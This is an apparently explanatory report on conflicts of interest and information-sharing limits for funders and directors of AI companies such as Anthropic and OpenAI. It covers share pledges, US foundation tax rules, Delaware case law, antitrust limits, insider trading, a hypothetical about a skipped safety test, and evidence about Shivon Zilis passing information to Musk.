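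The transfer was a sacrifice, and it removed the couple's most obvious motive for protecting Anthropic. But the nonprofit still gains when the share price rises, so if the money will pay for causes the couple care about, they have a reason to want the company to do well. Because they have not named the nonprofit, outsiders cannot tell who runs it, how it votes its shares, when it may sell them or whom it will fund. A transfer to a named charity with independent trustees and a schedule for selling would have removed more of the conflict.

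Moskovitz's public statements suggest that owning the shares has not stopped him from criticizing AI companies. On Anthropic's first day of trading, he told the newspaper that "A.I. is moving too fast" and called on Anthropic and its competitors to slow down. An owner worried mainly about the share price would not have said that then. His statements are weaker evidence that the shares don't influence grants, because he does not assess most grants himself. His foundation, Good Ventures, has no full-time staff and follows Coefficient Giving's recommendations, according to Wikipedia's *Good Ventures*. The staff who make those recommendations know where the donors' money comes from.

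### Whether the gains justify the conflict

The main argument for keeping the shares is that they can pay for a lot of safety work. If Moskovitz had refused to invest in Anthropic in 2021, another investor would probably have taken his place and kept the profit. By this argument, a somewhat biased funder with billions of dollars can do more good than an impartial one with far less, especially if it gives some of the money to people who disagree with it.

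The gains may also be well timed. AI shares should rise most if AI advances quickly, which is when safety researchers would most need money. Some effective altruists use the term "mission hedging" for owning assets that pay off when a charity has the most to do. A fund invested in government bonds would create less of a conflict of interest, but its value would not rise with AI's progress.

Employees have used the same argument. *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in a donation program in which the company adds up to three shares for every one they pledge. It cites an estimate that staff had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would bring in a company match of roughly $53 billion at $95 a share. An employee who refused shares to stay impartial would also give up that match.

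Much of the field could then depend on the companies it is meant to scrutinize. The same estimate put Anthropic's charitable commitments, excluding the founders' own pledges, at $156 billion on the first day of trading. By the following Monday the shares had fallen and the total was $144 billion. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to its charitable fund each time the company's value rises by 50% from a set starting point. Every charity that hopes for some of this money has a reason to want the share price to rise, even if it has never owned a share. Stan tied the next wave of safety funding, which could reach $40 billion a year, to two AI companies' stock-market listings.

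The argument for keeping shares is therefore strongest for a funder that sells them steadily and spreads the proceeds. A funder that holds everything in the hope of a higher price has a weak case, because its conflict lasts as long as it holds the shares, and its grantees may get the money after the most important decisions about AI have been made.

### What US tax law forbids

Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, must follow two rules that affect these holdings. Congress passed both in 1969, after complaints that rich families were using foundations to run their businesses.

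The rule on self-dealing bars almost any financial transaction between a foundation and its insiders, whom the law calls disqualified persons. These include large donors, the foundation's managers, their spouses and descendants, and companies in which these people hold more than 35% of the votes. A donor may give shares to the foundation but may not buy them back, even at a fair price. Anyone who breaks the rule owes a tax of 10% of the amount involved for each year, and 200% if they fail to undo the deal.

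The rule on excess business holdings limits a foundation and its insiders to a combined 20% of a company's voting shares, or 35% if unrelated people control the company. A foundation that holds no more than 2% is generally exempt, whatever its donors own. If a gift takes the foundation over the limit, it normally has five years to sell the excess.

Neither rule would restrict Moskovitz much, because he could donate his Anthropic shares freely and a stake of under 1% is well below the 2% limit. A founder of Anthropic who gave 80% of a 1.4% stake to a family foundation would also stay below the limit. But if all seven founders gave to the same foundation, it would own about 8% of the company, and its donors would control most of the votes through a special share. The foundation would probably have to sell most of the stock.

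The law does not cover the most important conflict here. If a foundation rejects a proposal from Anthropic's critics, it has made no deal with its donor, and the donor's shares may be far below the limit on holdings. A grant meant to raise the value of those shares could count as self-dealing, but that purpose would be hard to prove, and the law allows incidental benefits to donors. Neither the self-dealing rule nor the limit on holdings applies to ordinary public charities or to investment companies like Good Ventures LLC. Outsiders do not know which nonprofit received Moskovitz's stake, so they cannot tell whether the rules apply to it.

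### What the Anthropic founders' pledges would change

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give 80% of their shares in the company to philanthropic causes. Most of them own about 240 million shares. At the offer price of $83, the sums for one founder are:

- 240 million shares × $83 = about $19.9 billion
- 80% of the shares, or 192 million, pledged to charity = about $15.9 billion
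- 20%, or 48 million, kept = about $4 billion

For all seven founders, the pledged shares were worth about $112 billion at that price.

A pledge reduces a founder's personal financial interest in the share price. A $10 rise would add $2.4 billion to the value of all 240 million shares, but only $480 million to the part the founder plans to keep, which is still a very large incentive. The founder may also care about the value of the pledged shares, because a higher price means a larger gift to causes the founder has chosen.

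The pledge is not binding. Anthropic's stock-market filing describes the promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, as Canelakes reported, and the founders have not settled the dates, amounts or recipients. They also cannot yet sell most of their shares, because restrictions on sales by insiders may last up to a year after the offering. Until a founder gives shares away, the founder still owns the whole $19.9 billion and would lose about $10 billion on paper if a decision halved the share price.

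At least one Anthropic employee has described a legally binding commitment to give half of their equity to charity, the most that the company would match. The founders could have made a similar commitment with part of their holdings, or put shares into a charitable fund straight away. Dario Amodei has put about 4.6 million shares, roughly 2% of what he had, into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. He no longer owns those shares.

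Donors may keep power over the company even after they complete a gift. Amodei still votes those 4.6 million shares under agreements with the funds, according to Lichtenberg. The founders also jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. To keep a say in how it votes, a founder needs to retain only 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the offering (Sataua 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Keeping this control may be good for safety if the founders are more careful than other shareholders would be.

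### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Case | What it removes | What it costs or leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Karnofsky's ties to OpenAI staff, 2017 | Other people's ignorance of the conflict | Costs little, but the same person still decides |
| Recusal | A director who stays out of a vote on a relative's pay | That person's influence on one decision | The board loses a vote and some expertise, and the director keeps what they already know |
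| Pledging | Anthropic's founders | Most of the personal gain, if they keep the promise | Until the gift, the owner keeps the shares and can change their mind |
| Divestment | Moskovitz's transfer to a nonprofit, 2025 | Personal profit from the shares | Billions of dollars for the owner; the charity still depends on the price until it sells |
| Resignation | Muehlhauser, 2024 | The clash between two current jobs | The vote and access to new information; old confidences remain |

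Disclosure should come first because it takes little effort and the other remedies depend on it. A board cannot ask a director to recuse themselves over a marriage the board does not know about. Disclosure works best when the people who receive the information can act on it. A reader can treat Karnofsky's opinions on AI policy with more caution, but a nonprofit that needs a grant can do little about the funder owning shares in a company the nonprofit wants to investigate.

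Recusal suits a narrow conflict on a large board. Anthropic's board was small, and in early 2024 Muehlhauser's three colleagues were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. If he had recused himself from every discussion that touched on regulation, the Amodeis, siblings who ran the company, would have had two of the remaining three votes. He would also have missed many of the debates that a safety-minded director was there to join.

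Selling or giving away shares removes only the financial conflict of interest. In an online argument about whether safety staff should accept equity, one Anthropic employee said their shares hardly affected their judgment, and friends, status and a secure job probably affected it more. A critic replied that people do not notice everything that influences them. Both may be right. Selling every share would leave the employee with the same friends and loyalties, and would not have changed Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president.

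Giving up shares can still make a person easier to believe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic over safety in September 2026, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before he would have received any equity. He therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", as AI company staff who warn of disaster are often accused of doing. He also gave up his influence inside the company. His resignation post had more than 115 million views.

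A funder can best deal with a conflict of interest before choosing who will take the board seat. Open Philanthropy knew about the engagement and the shared house in 2017 and chose Karnofsky anyway. Another staff member would have had fewer personal ties to OpenAI and might have been able to stay on the board when the Amodeis left to start Anthropic, but might also have had less standing with OpenAI's leaders.

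## What a director may tell the funder behind the seat

A funder with an employee on an AI company's board will usually want to hear what happens there. How much the employee may repeat depends mainly on whether the funder owns shares and what agreements the parties have signed. Most of the relevant law comes from Delaware, because OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated there and American courts normally judge directors by the law of the state of incorporation.

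### Wide access and a duty of silence

Directors have a right to see almost all of a company's information. Delaware judges call this right "essentially unfettered", and it extends to advice from the company's lawyers. A director needs the information to supervise the managers, and may use it only for the company's purposes. Passing it to an employer, a donor or a friend for their own use breaches the duty of loyalty. The duty of confidentiality continues after the director leaves the board.

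A company generally cannot withhold documents from a director just because it fears a leak, though the company can sue if the director misuses them. A director's request for documents must also serve the director's role on the board. In a 2010 case, a Delaware judge turned down a director who wanted company records for the benefit of his venture capital firm, which hoped to buy the company.

### When an investor may know what its director knows

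Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founder of its largest shareholder, OTK Associates, which held about 13.9% of the common stock. In March 2013 OTK announced that it would nominate its own candidates for the board. The other directors began working on a refinancing plan, and when Kalisman asked, they told him nothing was happening. He learned of the plan the day before the vote, in an email with nearly 400 pages attached. He sued, and the company tried to keep its lawyers' advice from him.

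J. Travis Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, mostly sided with Kalisman. Laster (2013), in *Kalisman v. Friedman*, reasoned that all directors are joint clients of the company's lawyers, so the company cannot keep legal advice from one of them. He recognised three exceptions:

- The parties agreed in advance to limit what the director would see.
- The board openly set up a committee without the director, and the committee took its own legal advice.
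- The director and the company had become opponents on the matter, and the director could no longer reasonably expect the company's lawyers to be acting for him.

Laster added that if a director is a shareholder's designee, and everyone understands that the director represents that shareholder, the shareholder may generally have the same information as the director. He did not need to apply this to OTK, because Kalisman had promised not to share privileged material with it. A blog post, *Must Designated Directors Keep A Secret?* (2013), argued that Laster's statement seemed to conflict with what another Delaware judge, William Allen, had written in 1993.

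Laster applied the rule ten years later. Ira Weiss was a partner in a venture capital firm whose funds owned about 15% of FairXchange, a futures exchange. The holders of its preferred stock could name one director, and they chose Weiss. In October 2021 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase offered to buy FairXchange for $285 million, and it soon raised the offer to $330 million. Weiss wanted to hire an investment banker and look for other buyers. His two fellow directors shut him out of much of the negotiation, and in December other investors voted him off the board, a day after he formally demanded the documents.

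The funds later went to court to have their shares valued, and the company refused to give them its lawyers' communications from Weiss's time on the board. Laster (2023), in *Hyde Park Venture Partners v. FairXchange*, ordered the company to hand over most of them. Weiss managed the funds while he was a director, and a person cannot keep what he knows as a director separate from what he knows as a fund manager. The company could have used any of the three exceptions but had not, so the funds were inside what Laster called the "circle of confidentiality".

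Both disputes were about evidence in a lawsuit, so they give directors less freedom to share information than they may seem to. A company may lose the right to withhold a lawyer's letter from an investor and still have a good claim against a director who misused the letter. Laster warned that directors who share information with their investors do so at their own risk, and can be liable if they let anyone use it for an improper purpose.

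Another judge on the same court, Paul Fioravanti, set clearer limits in January 2024. Companies controlled by the investor Carl Icahn owned about 1.4% of Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines. They nominated Andrew Teno, an employee of another Icahn company, and Illumina's shareholders elected him to the board. Teno gave Icahn's side confidential legal material, which it used to sue other Illumina directors. In *Icahn Partners v. deSouza*, Fioravanti (2024) struck the passages based on that material from the complaint.

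Fioravanti found that earlier judges had allowed sharing in two situations. In one, the shareholder had a right to choose the director, by contract or because it held enough votes. In the other, the director also controlled the shareholder or owed it fiduciary duties, as Weiss did to his funds. Icahn's companies had only nominated Teno, and he was an ordinary employee with no power over them. Fioravanti left open whether sharing might be proper in other circumstances, and acknowledged that the court had no bright-line rule.

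### Whether the rule helps a grantmaker

These cases probably offer little help to a grantmaker that owns no shares, because every funder in the decisions Fioravanti reviewed was a shareholder. Judges let investors receive information partly because investors commonly appoint directors to monitor their investments. A donor may want to know how the recipient is using the grant, but it has no investment to protect.

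Karnofsky would have had the best argument for an exception. He ran Open Philanthropy while he sat on OpenAI's board, so he could not have forgotten OpenAI's plans while working at Open Philanthropy. His seat also came with the grant. A judge might have extended the reasoning about Weiss to him, but that would have been a new step, and it is not clear that it would have let him brief the rest of his staff.

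Muehlhauser's position at Anthropic was weaker because he was an employee of Open Philanthropy, much as Teno was an employee of an Icahn company, and Open Philanthropy was not among Anthropic's first-round investors. Even if Open Philanthropy had an informal say in who filled the seat, Muehlhauser would have been unwise to treat it as entitled to the board's papers.

Owning shares does not fully solve the problem. Fioravanti quoted an article co-written by Laster, which explains that a director who may share information with an investor inside a "silo" may not share it outside that silo. A donor's investment company and grantmaking charity can easily be in different silos, even if the same family pays for both. Moskovitz joined the Vicarious board through an investment by Good Ventures LLC. Under the Delaware approach, he could use what he learned there to manage that investment, but he could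 not necessarily share it with Open Philanthropy's grantmakers. This may be why Open Philanthropy seemed to know so little about Vicarious in 2017.

### How nonprofit boards differ

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody can claim a right to its confidential information as one. A funder with a right to elect or appoint a director would look more like the investors in the Delaware cases than an ordinary donor would, however large the donation.

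Part of the Delaware rule does apply to nonprofits. It began in 1987 with *Kirby v. Kirby*, a dispute among four siblings who were directors of a nonstock corporation, the legal form Delaware nonprofits use. After one sibling removed the other three from the board, the judge let them see legal advice from their time as directors. The ruling helps a nonprofit director who wants information, but the siblings were not asking to pass the advice to a donor.

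California's courts have been stricter about sharing. In *Coley v. Eskaton* (2020), a controlling member had elected a director to the board of a nonprofit mutual benefit corporation, which exists to serve its members. The courts found that the director had breached a duty by disclosing the nonprofit's confidential legal information. JD Supra's *California And Vice Chancellor Laster Are 180˚ Apart* contrasted this with Laster's approach. A donor with no power to elect directors has a weaker claim to what they know than that member did, so it should not expect them to share it. The ruling would not bind a Delaware court, but it is a warning for a nonprofit that works in California, as OpenAI did.

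Telling a funder confidential information can serve a nonprofit's mission, for example if the news persuades the funder to pay for urgent safety work. But the board as a whole should decide whether to share it, because one director may misjudge how the disclosure will affect fundraising, staff or security. A grant agreement can also require the organisation to report on its safety work, and the funder can then share the reports among its staff as the agreement allows. Those reports are a more dependable source of information than a director with divided loyalties.

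### What contracts and board policies change

Companies and investors can set most of these rules themselves. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2016) advised that Delaware's default rule may let a fund's director share information with the fund unless something prohibits it, so a company that wants tighter limits has to set them. After Fioravanti's ruling, investors can rely on that advice most safely if they have a right to choose the director.

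The National Venture Capital Association, the trade body for US venture investors, publishes model contracts that many startups adapt. In its model investors' rights agreement, investors promise to keep the company's information confidential and to use it only to monitor their investment. They can show it to their lawyers and accountants, and in the ordinary course of business to their partners and affiliates, who must also keep it confidential. Investors may back competing companies under the agreement, but they remain responsible for leaking confidential information.

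The limit on use matters most for a charitable investor. A funder could read a company's test results to decide whether to buy more shares, but using them to choose which outside evaluator deserves a grant would not be monitoring an investment, even if the contract let the funder's staff see them. A funder that wants to use board information for its charitable work has to negotiate that permission separately, and a company has good reasons to refuse.

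A code of conduct can also forbid sharing that a director thought was allowed. Illumina's code forbade directors to give out confidential information except as their duties required, and Teno had agreed to follow it. Teno said he had told another director at a board dinner that he passed Icahn "the important stuff", and that nobody had objected. Fioravanti was not persuaded, particularly because Illumina soon afterwards reminded directors in writing that board material was confidential. A funder-director should therefore get written permission that specifies who at the funder may receive information, on which subjects, and what they may do with it.

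The funder should also promise, before the appointment, that the employee may keep the company's secrets from their own manager. Otherwise the employee may face pressure at annual review time to share more. Fioravanti noted that Icahn's side had found no case in which an ordinary job created duties that overrode a director's duties to the company.

### Why an observer's duties usually come from a contract

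Directors owe fiduciary duties because they have power over a company that belongs to other people, or that exists for a purpose other than their own benefit. An observer has no such power, so the usual reason for those duties doesn't apply.

The leading case is about Tibet Pharmaceuticals, a Chinese medicine company that sold shares to the public without mentioning in its offering document that its operating business had defaulted on a government loan. The share price collapsed, and investors sued two board observers, among others, under section 11 of the Securities Act, which can make directors pay for false statements in such documents. The company had told investors that the observers might "significantly influence" the board's decisions.

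In *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals Inc* (2019), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region that includes Delaware, ruled two to one for the observers. It said they were unlike directors because they could not vote, shareholders could not remove them, and their loyalty was to the investment bank that had chosen them. The offering document described the directors' fiduciary duties and listed none for the observers. The majority thought influence was not the same as power, since an outside analyst with a good reputation might also sway a board.

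Some observers may still owe fiduciary duties despite this decision. The judges were interpreting one section of a securities law and looked only at how the offering document described the two men. The law firm Kramer Levin has noted that the law on observers' liability is still undeveloped. An observer who started giving managers orders could look much more like a director.

A contract can also impose a duty of secrecy on an observer that is close to a director's. The venture capital association's model terms require observers to keep board information confidential and to act "in a fiduciary manner" with it. The company may also withhold papers to protect trade secrets or legal privilege. Moskovitz's freedom to discuss Anthropic's board meetings with his grantmakers would have depended on terms like these. An observer with a loosely worded agreement could share more than a director, but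 the company would probably respond by showing the observer less.

### Information that reaches a competitor

A funder-director may also learn things that would be valuable to another AI company. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law of 1914, forbids one person to be a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. Congress wanted to remove the opportunity for rivals to coordinate, so the government does not have to prove that they did. According to the law firm BCLP, under the thresholds announced in January 2025, the ban applied only if each company had more than $51.38 million in capital, surplus and undivided profits, and did not apply if either had less than $5.138 million in competing sales. The law also exempts companies whose competing sales are a very small share of their total sales.

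A director who works for a foundation does not normally break this law, because the foundation does not sell AI. Karnofsky's overlap with his wife's new company, Anthropic, was probably not a section 8 problem either, because marriage alone does not make one spouse the other's representative and Anthropic had no product on sale in 2021. The risk arises when one funder has people on the boards of two AI developers. Courts have accepted that an organisation can break the law by sending representatives to rival boards, even if no individual sits on both.

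Venture capital firms face the same difficulty. *Andreessen Horowitz DOJ probe* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that the US Department of Justice was investigating whether Andreessen Horowitz partners sat on the boards of competing AI companies. According to *The $17 billion DoorDash-Instacart deal puts a spotlight on a16z* (Garfinkle, 2026), Sequoia Capital partners sat on the boards of two rival food and grocery delivery companies, an arrangement that an antitrust scholar called likely illegal. A charitable funder that wanted a safety-minded director at every leading laboratory would face the same questions, and its good intentions would not be a defence.

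Microsoft's role at OpenAI tested whether observers are any safer than directors. The company, which had reportedly invested $13 billion in OpenAI, gained a board observer after Altman's return in November 2023. It gave up the role in July 2024, while regulators in the European Union, Britain and the United States were examining the partnership. Microsoft wrote that the new board had made good progress and an observer was no longer necessary. A competition lawyer quoted in ABC News' *Microsoft quits OpenAI board seat* thought the regulators had heavily influenced the decision, which seems likely given the timing.

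Apple had been due to take a similar role but also dropped its plan (Bass, 2024). OpenAI said it would have no observers and would instead hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors. An observer normally receives the same papers as the directors, whereas a company can choose what to present at such a meeting. The meetings are therefore much less informative for a funder interested in safety.

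Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought the issue to court. He alleged that Reid Hoffman was a director of both Microsoft and OpenAI from 2017 to 2023, and that a Microsoft executive, Deannah Templeton, was then a non-voting member of OpenAI's board. OpenAI's side replied that there was nothing to decide because both had left. In January 2025 the US antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, filed a brief on the law, *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), without taking a position on Musk's allegations.

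The agencies argued that an observer can sometimes count as a director, for example when a company sends one to get into a rival's meeting that it could not lawfully attend through a director. They also argued that resigning does not automatically end a case, because the competitor may still have sensitive information. The agencies' view of observers had support from both parties. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who later chaired the trade commission, supported the filing. His *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) objected only to an additional argument based on a different law.

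No court has decided whether Microsoft's observer broke the law. The 2026 trial covered only unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026), and the judge dismissed those claims after a jury found that Musk had sued too late. In July she issued an order that could revive his antitrust claims, although she had sounded sceptical of them, according to *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026). Until a court rules, a funder should assume that calling its representative an observer offers little protection.

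A director may learn of a way to defeat a model's safeguards that would probably work on a rival's model too. Warning the rival could prevent harm, but the director should ask the company to send the warning rather than contact the rival privately. The company can then describe the flaw without revealing release dates, prices or computing plans. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies already have more room for joint safety work than many people assume.

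### What changes once the company is listed

Directors and funders have to be more careful after a company sells shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November 2026. US law forbids people with a duty to a company from trading its shares using important information that the public does not have. They also may not tip off someone else to trade in exchange for a personal benefit, and courts can treat a gift of information to a friend or relative as a benefit. These fraud rules also cover private companies, but after a listing there are buyers every day, so it is easier to profit quickly from even a small piece of inside information.

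A funder does not commit insider trading just by using confidential information to choose a grant. But it may have helped its director breach confidentiality, and having the information can prevent it from selling shares. Fioravanti noted that a shareholder who expects to receive information from its director also becomes an insider. He thought most activist investors would therefore prefer not to receive confidential information.

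A charity whose money is mostly in Anthropic stock could face a serious problem if its representative on the board tells its chief executive that a major flaw will delay the next model. The charity may have to stop selling shares until the news is public or out of date, even if it needs cash to pay grants. It can reduce the risk by keeping the director away from the staff who manage the shares. It can also adopt a written plan for automatic sales at a time when it has no inside information. Directors who adopt such a plan for themselves have to wait at least 90 days before the first sale.

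Section 16 of the Securities Exchange Act also requires directors of listed companies to give the company any profit they make by buying and selling its shares within six months, even if they had no inside information. The US Supreme Court wrote in *Blau v. Lehman* (1962) that an investment bank could itself count as a director if it had deputized one of its partners to act for it on the board. The rule could also apply to a funder that trades often and treats its employee on the board as its delegate. Appointing an observer instead of a director might not avoid the rule, because securities regulators have said that applying the section should depend on access to inside information rather than titles.

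### A skipped safety test

Suppose Ruth works for a foundation that funds AI safety research and owns no shares in AI companies. She is also a director of a listed AI company in Delaware, whose code of conduct makes board papers confidential. On Monday Ruth learns from the board papers that managers released a model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, although the company's published safety policy requires that test. On Thursday her colleagues at the foundation will decide whether to give $3 million to an outside laboratory that would run such tests. They are inclined to refuse because they believe the companies already run them.

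Ruth can speak freely inside the boardroom, and she should do so at once. She can ask the chief executive to name whoever approved the release, request the records, and propose that the company run the test now and restrict the model until it has the results. She can ask the company's lawyers whether its public statements are still true. Keeping quiet could breach her duty as a director. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, for having no board-level system to monitor food safety before a listeria outbreak killed three people. A director who sees a clear warning and ignores it also risks liability.

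She should not recuse herself from this discussion. Her job at a safety foundation gives her a strong opinion about testing, but an opinion is not a conflict of interest, and the company presumably wanted her expertise. If managers propose hiring the same outside laboratory, she should tell the board that her foundation may fund it. She should then abstain from the vote on that contract, because it could help or hurt her employer's project.

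Ruth may consult her own lawyer in confidence. Delaware directors can get help examining company records, but a company may be able to object to an adviser whose interests conflict with its own. The foundation's lawyer is a poor choice because the foundation would benefit from the company's confidential information.

She may not tell the grant team about the skipped test. She also should not hint at it, such as by urging them to look again at whether companies test properly, because a colleague who knows about her board seat would easily guess what she meant. Telling only the foundation's president would still be a breach, because the president is no more entitled to the information than the grant team. She may not tell the outside laboratory either, even though it could use the information to improve its application.

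Saying nothing is not enough if Ruth helps to decide the grant, because she knows that her colleagues' main reason for refusing it is wrong. She may be using the company's secret for the foundation if she votes for the grant, and she is letting the foundation down if she votes against it to avoid suspicion. She cannot forget the information, so recusal is the only safe course unless the company agrees to let her share it.

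If Ruth usually votes on such grants and suddenly recuses herself on Tuesday, her colleagues may conclude that something has gone wrong at the company. She should have recused herself from all grants for testing the company's models, or those of its rivals, on the day she joined the board. Her colleagues could then infer nothing from her absence on Thursday. The foundation would lose her advice on some of the subjects she knows best, which it should consider before agreeing to the seat.

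Ruth can ask the company for permission to tell a few named people at the foundation. The board might agree if it wants outside help with testing, and would probably make those people sign an NDA limiting how they may use the information. It would also have to consider whether any of them own shares in the company. If the board refuses, she can vote against the managers, have her objection put in the minutes or resign, but resigning would not free her to tell the foundation. Whistleblower laws may protect her if she reports to the authorities, but not if she privately briefs the foundation.

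The answer depends on the facts:

| If the facts were different | What Ruth could do |
|---|---|
| The foundation owned shares, and a contract let it choose a director and receive board information | Tell the people the contract covers, who could use the news only as it allows; they would probably have to stop trading the shares, and Ruth would still stay out of the grant decision |
| Ruth ran the foundation | Hand the grant decision to a deputy or the foundation's board, without explaining what she had learned |
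| Ruth were an observer | Follow her observer agreement, which would probably forbid her to tell the grant team |
| The company had announced the missed test | Discuss the announcement with anyone, but not what the board said in private |

The grant team can still ask the company directly whether it ran every test its policy requires before the release. The company may decline to answer. If it gives a false answer and Ruth finds out, she should press the managers to correct it, as she would if they had misled anyone else.

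## How information about OpenAI reached Elon Musk

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The trial produced the fullest public record of how information can pass from an AI organisation to a donor, because lawyers put private messages into evidence and people from both sides testified under oath. Much of the record concerns Zilis, who began advising OpenAI in 2016, later also worked for Musk, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023. There is good evidence that she passed him information while she was an adviser, and much less that she did so as a director.

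### Musk's donations and departure

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, according to a January 2026 ruling by the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). About $25 million came in quarterly payments of $5 million, and the other $12.7 million paid OpenAI's office rent. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) put its charitable contributions for those years at about $133.2 million, so Musk supplied more than a quarter of them. He also co-chaired the board with Altman.

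By 2017 the founders expected to need far more money than donors would give. Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever seemed to prefer adding a for-profit company, while Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla. In September Musk told the others either to leave or to continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding them until they committed to stay. Altman and Brockman assured him they wanted to keep the nonprofit. But in November Brockman wrote in his private notes that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" and that they wanted Musk out.

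Brockman's notes show why a donor might want a source of information besides the organisation's leaders, although he testified that the notes expressed frustration rather than a plan.

Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018. He agreed to continue donating and advising, and paid nearly $10 million more towards the rent, with the last payment in September 2020. But at a staff meeting that February, he told 50 to 60 employees that Tesla would soon compete with OpenAI for engineers, which he presented as a conflict of interest. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, described the meeting in court, according to The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026).

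### What Zilis passed on before she joined the board

In OpenAI's early days, Brockman offered Zilis the job of chief operating officer. She turned it down because OpenAI had no products yet, and instead advised it without pay for about ten hours a week. She met Musk through this work and later worked for him 80 to 100 hours a week across Tesla, the rocket company SpaceX and the brain-implant company Neuralink.

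During the 2017 talks about raising money, Zilis often told Musk and Sam Teller, another of his employees, about her conversations with the other founders, Local News Matters reported from the courtroom. But Musk was still a director, with a right to see almost all of OpenAI's information, and the other founders used Zilis to reach him too. Brockman emailed her, for example, when he wanted to assure Musk that he would like to keep the nonprofit. Zilis testified that the founders were "kind of bad at speaking together sometimes", Hinchliffe reported.

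Musk's resignation made these conversations more sensitive, because he no longer had a director's right to information. In 2018, after he left the board, Zilis texted him to ask whether she should stay close to OpenAI "to keep info flowing" or begin to pull away. She wrote that the "trust game" was about to get tricky and asked how to do right by him. Gold reports in *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness* that Musk told her to stay "close and friendly" and said he planned to try to recruit several OpenAI employees for Tesla. Zilis continued to advise OpenAI and sometimes told Musk and Teller what was happening there.

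The exchange is the best evidence for OpenAI's claim that she was Musk's informant. She asked the donor rather than OpenAI how close she should stay, and he was planning to hire OpenAI's staff when he answered. But she sent the message about two years before she became a director. Some accounts make this timing unclear. The judge's order calls her a board member in describing the events of 2017, and OPB called her a "then-board member" when it reported that she had kept Musk informed after he left.

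An adviser does not normally owe a director's fiduciary duties, but a contract can require an adviser to keep secrets. The trial coverage does not mention whether Zilis had signed such a contract, and it gives few details of what she told Musk in 2018 and 2019. News that OpenAI was still looking for investors would have been fairly harmless, and Musk might have heard it from Altman anyway. The name of a researcher who was thinking of leaving would have been much more useful to Musk, who was recruiting for Tesla.

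Altman also sent Musk information directly, including draft terms for the new for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. Musk replied to neither, according to the judge's order, though he asked Altman to say publicly that Musk had no financial interest in the company. At some point Musk considered investing, but he declined and said he was "supportive in spirit".

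Altman gave Musk updates, but the judge found no evidence that he had told Musk about the details of the cap on investors' profits or about OpenAI moving nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. She also wrote in her order that people close to Musk "received intel on OpenAI's plans", but did not describe what they learned.

### What the evidence shows about her time as a director

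Altman invited Zilis to join the board in 2020. OpenAI's leaders knew that she worked for Musk and had often carried messages between him and them. She testified that she accepted because few people were trying to build advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. She also said that she did not discuss her work at OpenAI with Musk after she became a director.

OpenAI disputed this description of Zilis. Frances Wang reported in ABC7's live updates on the trial that William Savitt, one of OpenAI's lawyers, said Zilis's relationship with Musk put her in a position to pass him information, "which she did". Savitt did not say when she had done so. Amy Miller (2026) reported in *Mother of Musk's children testifies about OpenAI origins at US trial* that Zilis spent hours in court rejecting OpenAI's argument that she had been Musk's informant.

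In an account of the trial for CNN that goes further than most, Gold concludes from the evidence that Zilis remained a go-between for Musk and the people running OpenAI up to 2023, when he set up a rival company. That would cover almost all her time on the board. But she may have been passing on messages that both sides wanted delivered, and Altman was still asking her in 2023 how to approach Musk. The press's specific examples of her informing Musk about OpenAI come from 2017 and 2018, and no report describes her giving him a confidential board paper or telling him of a confidential decision while she was a director.

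Her votes also do not suggest that she followed Musk's orders. In 2023 she supported Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which he later described as the moment when the other founders "stole the charity". This is good evidence that she voted independently, though a director can vote against a donor's wishes and still tell him what the board discussed.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. OpenAI was defending itself against Musk, whom it called a frustrated competitor. Zilis worked for Musk, had four children with him and had originally joined the lawsuit on his side, before withdrawing at her own request. Her denial alone does not prove that she kept the board's secrets, but OpenAI has not publicly shown that she disclosed them.

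### The tie that the board did not know about

Zilis and Musk had a brief romantic encounter after they met in 2016. In late 2020, the year she joined the board, he offered to be a sperm donor if she wanted children. She had twins by IVF in 2021. She had signed an agreement to keep the father's identity confidential, and did not tell even her own father.

In July 2022, months after the births, Business Insider told Zilis it was about to report that Musk was the father of her children. By one account, she then told Altman and Brockman, but Brockman remembered first learning about the children from media reports.

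The confidentiality agreement explains the delay in telling the board but does not justify it. Musk was a former donor with strong opinions about OpenAI, and she was now the mother of his children as well as his employee. The board needed to know this to decide which discussions she should join. She could have asked Musk to let her tell the other directors in confidence. If he had refused, she could have resigned without giving the reason. Press accounts of her testimony do not mention her doing either.

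Brockman testified that some directors thought the news was a reason to remove Zilis, but that he, Altman and Sutskever wanted her to stay. She had told them that her relationship with Musk was platonic. Brockman said he trusted her to manage any conflict herself.

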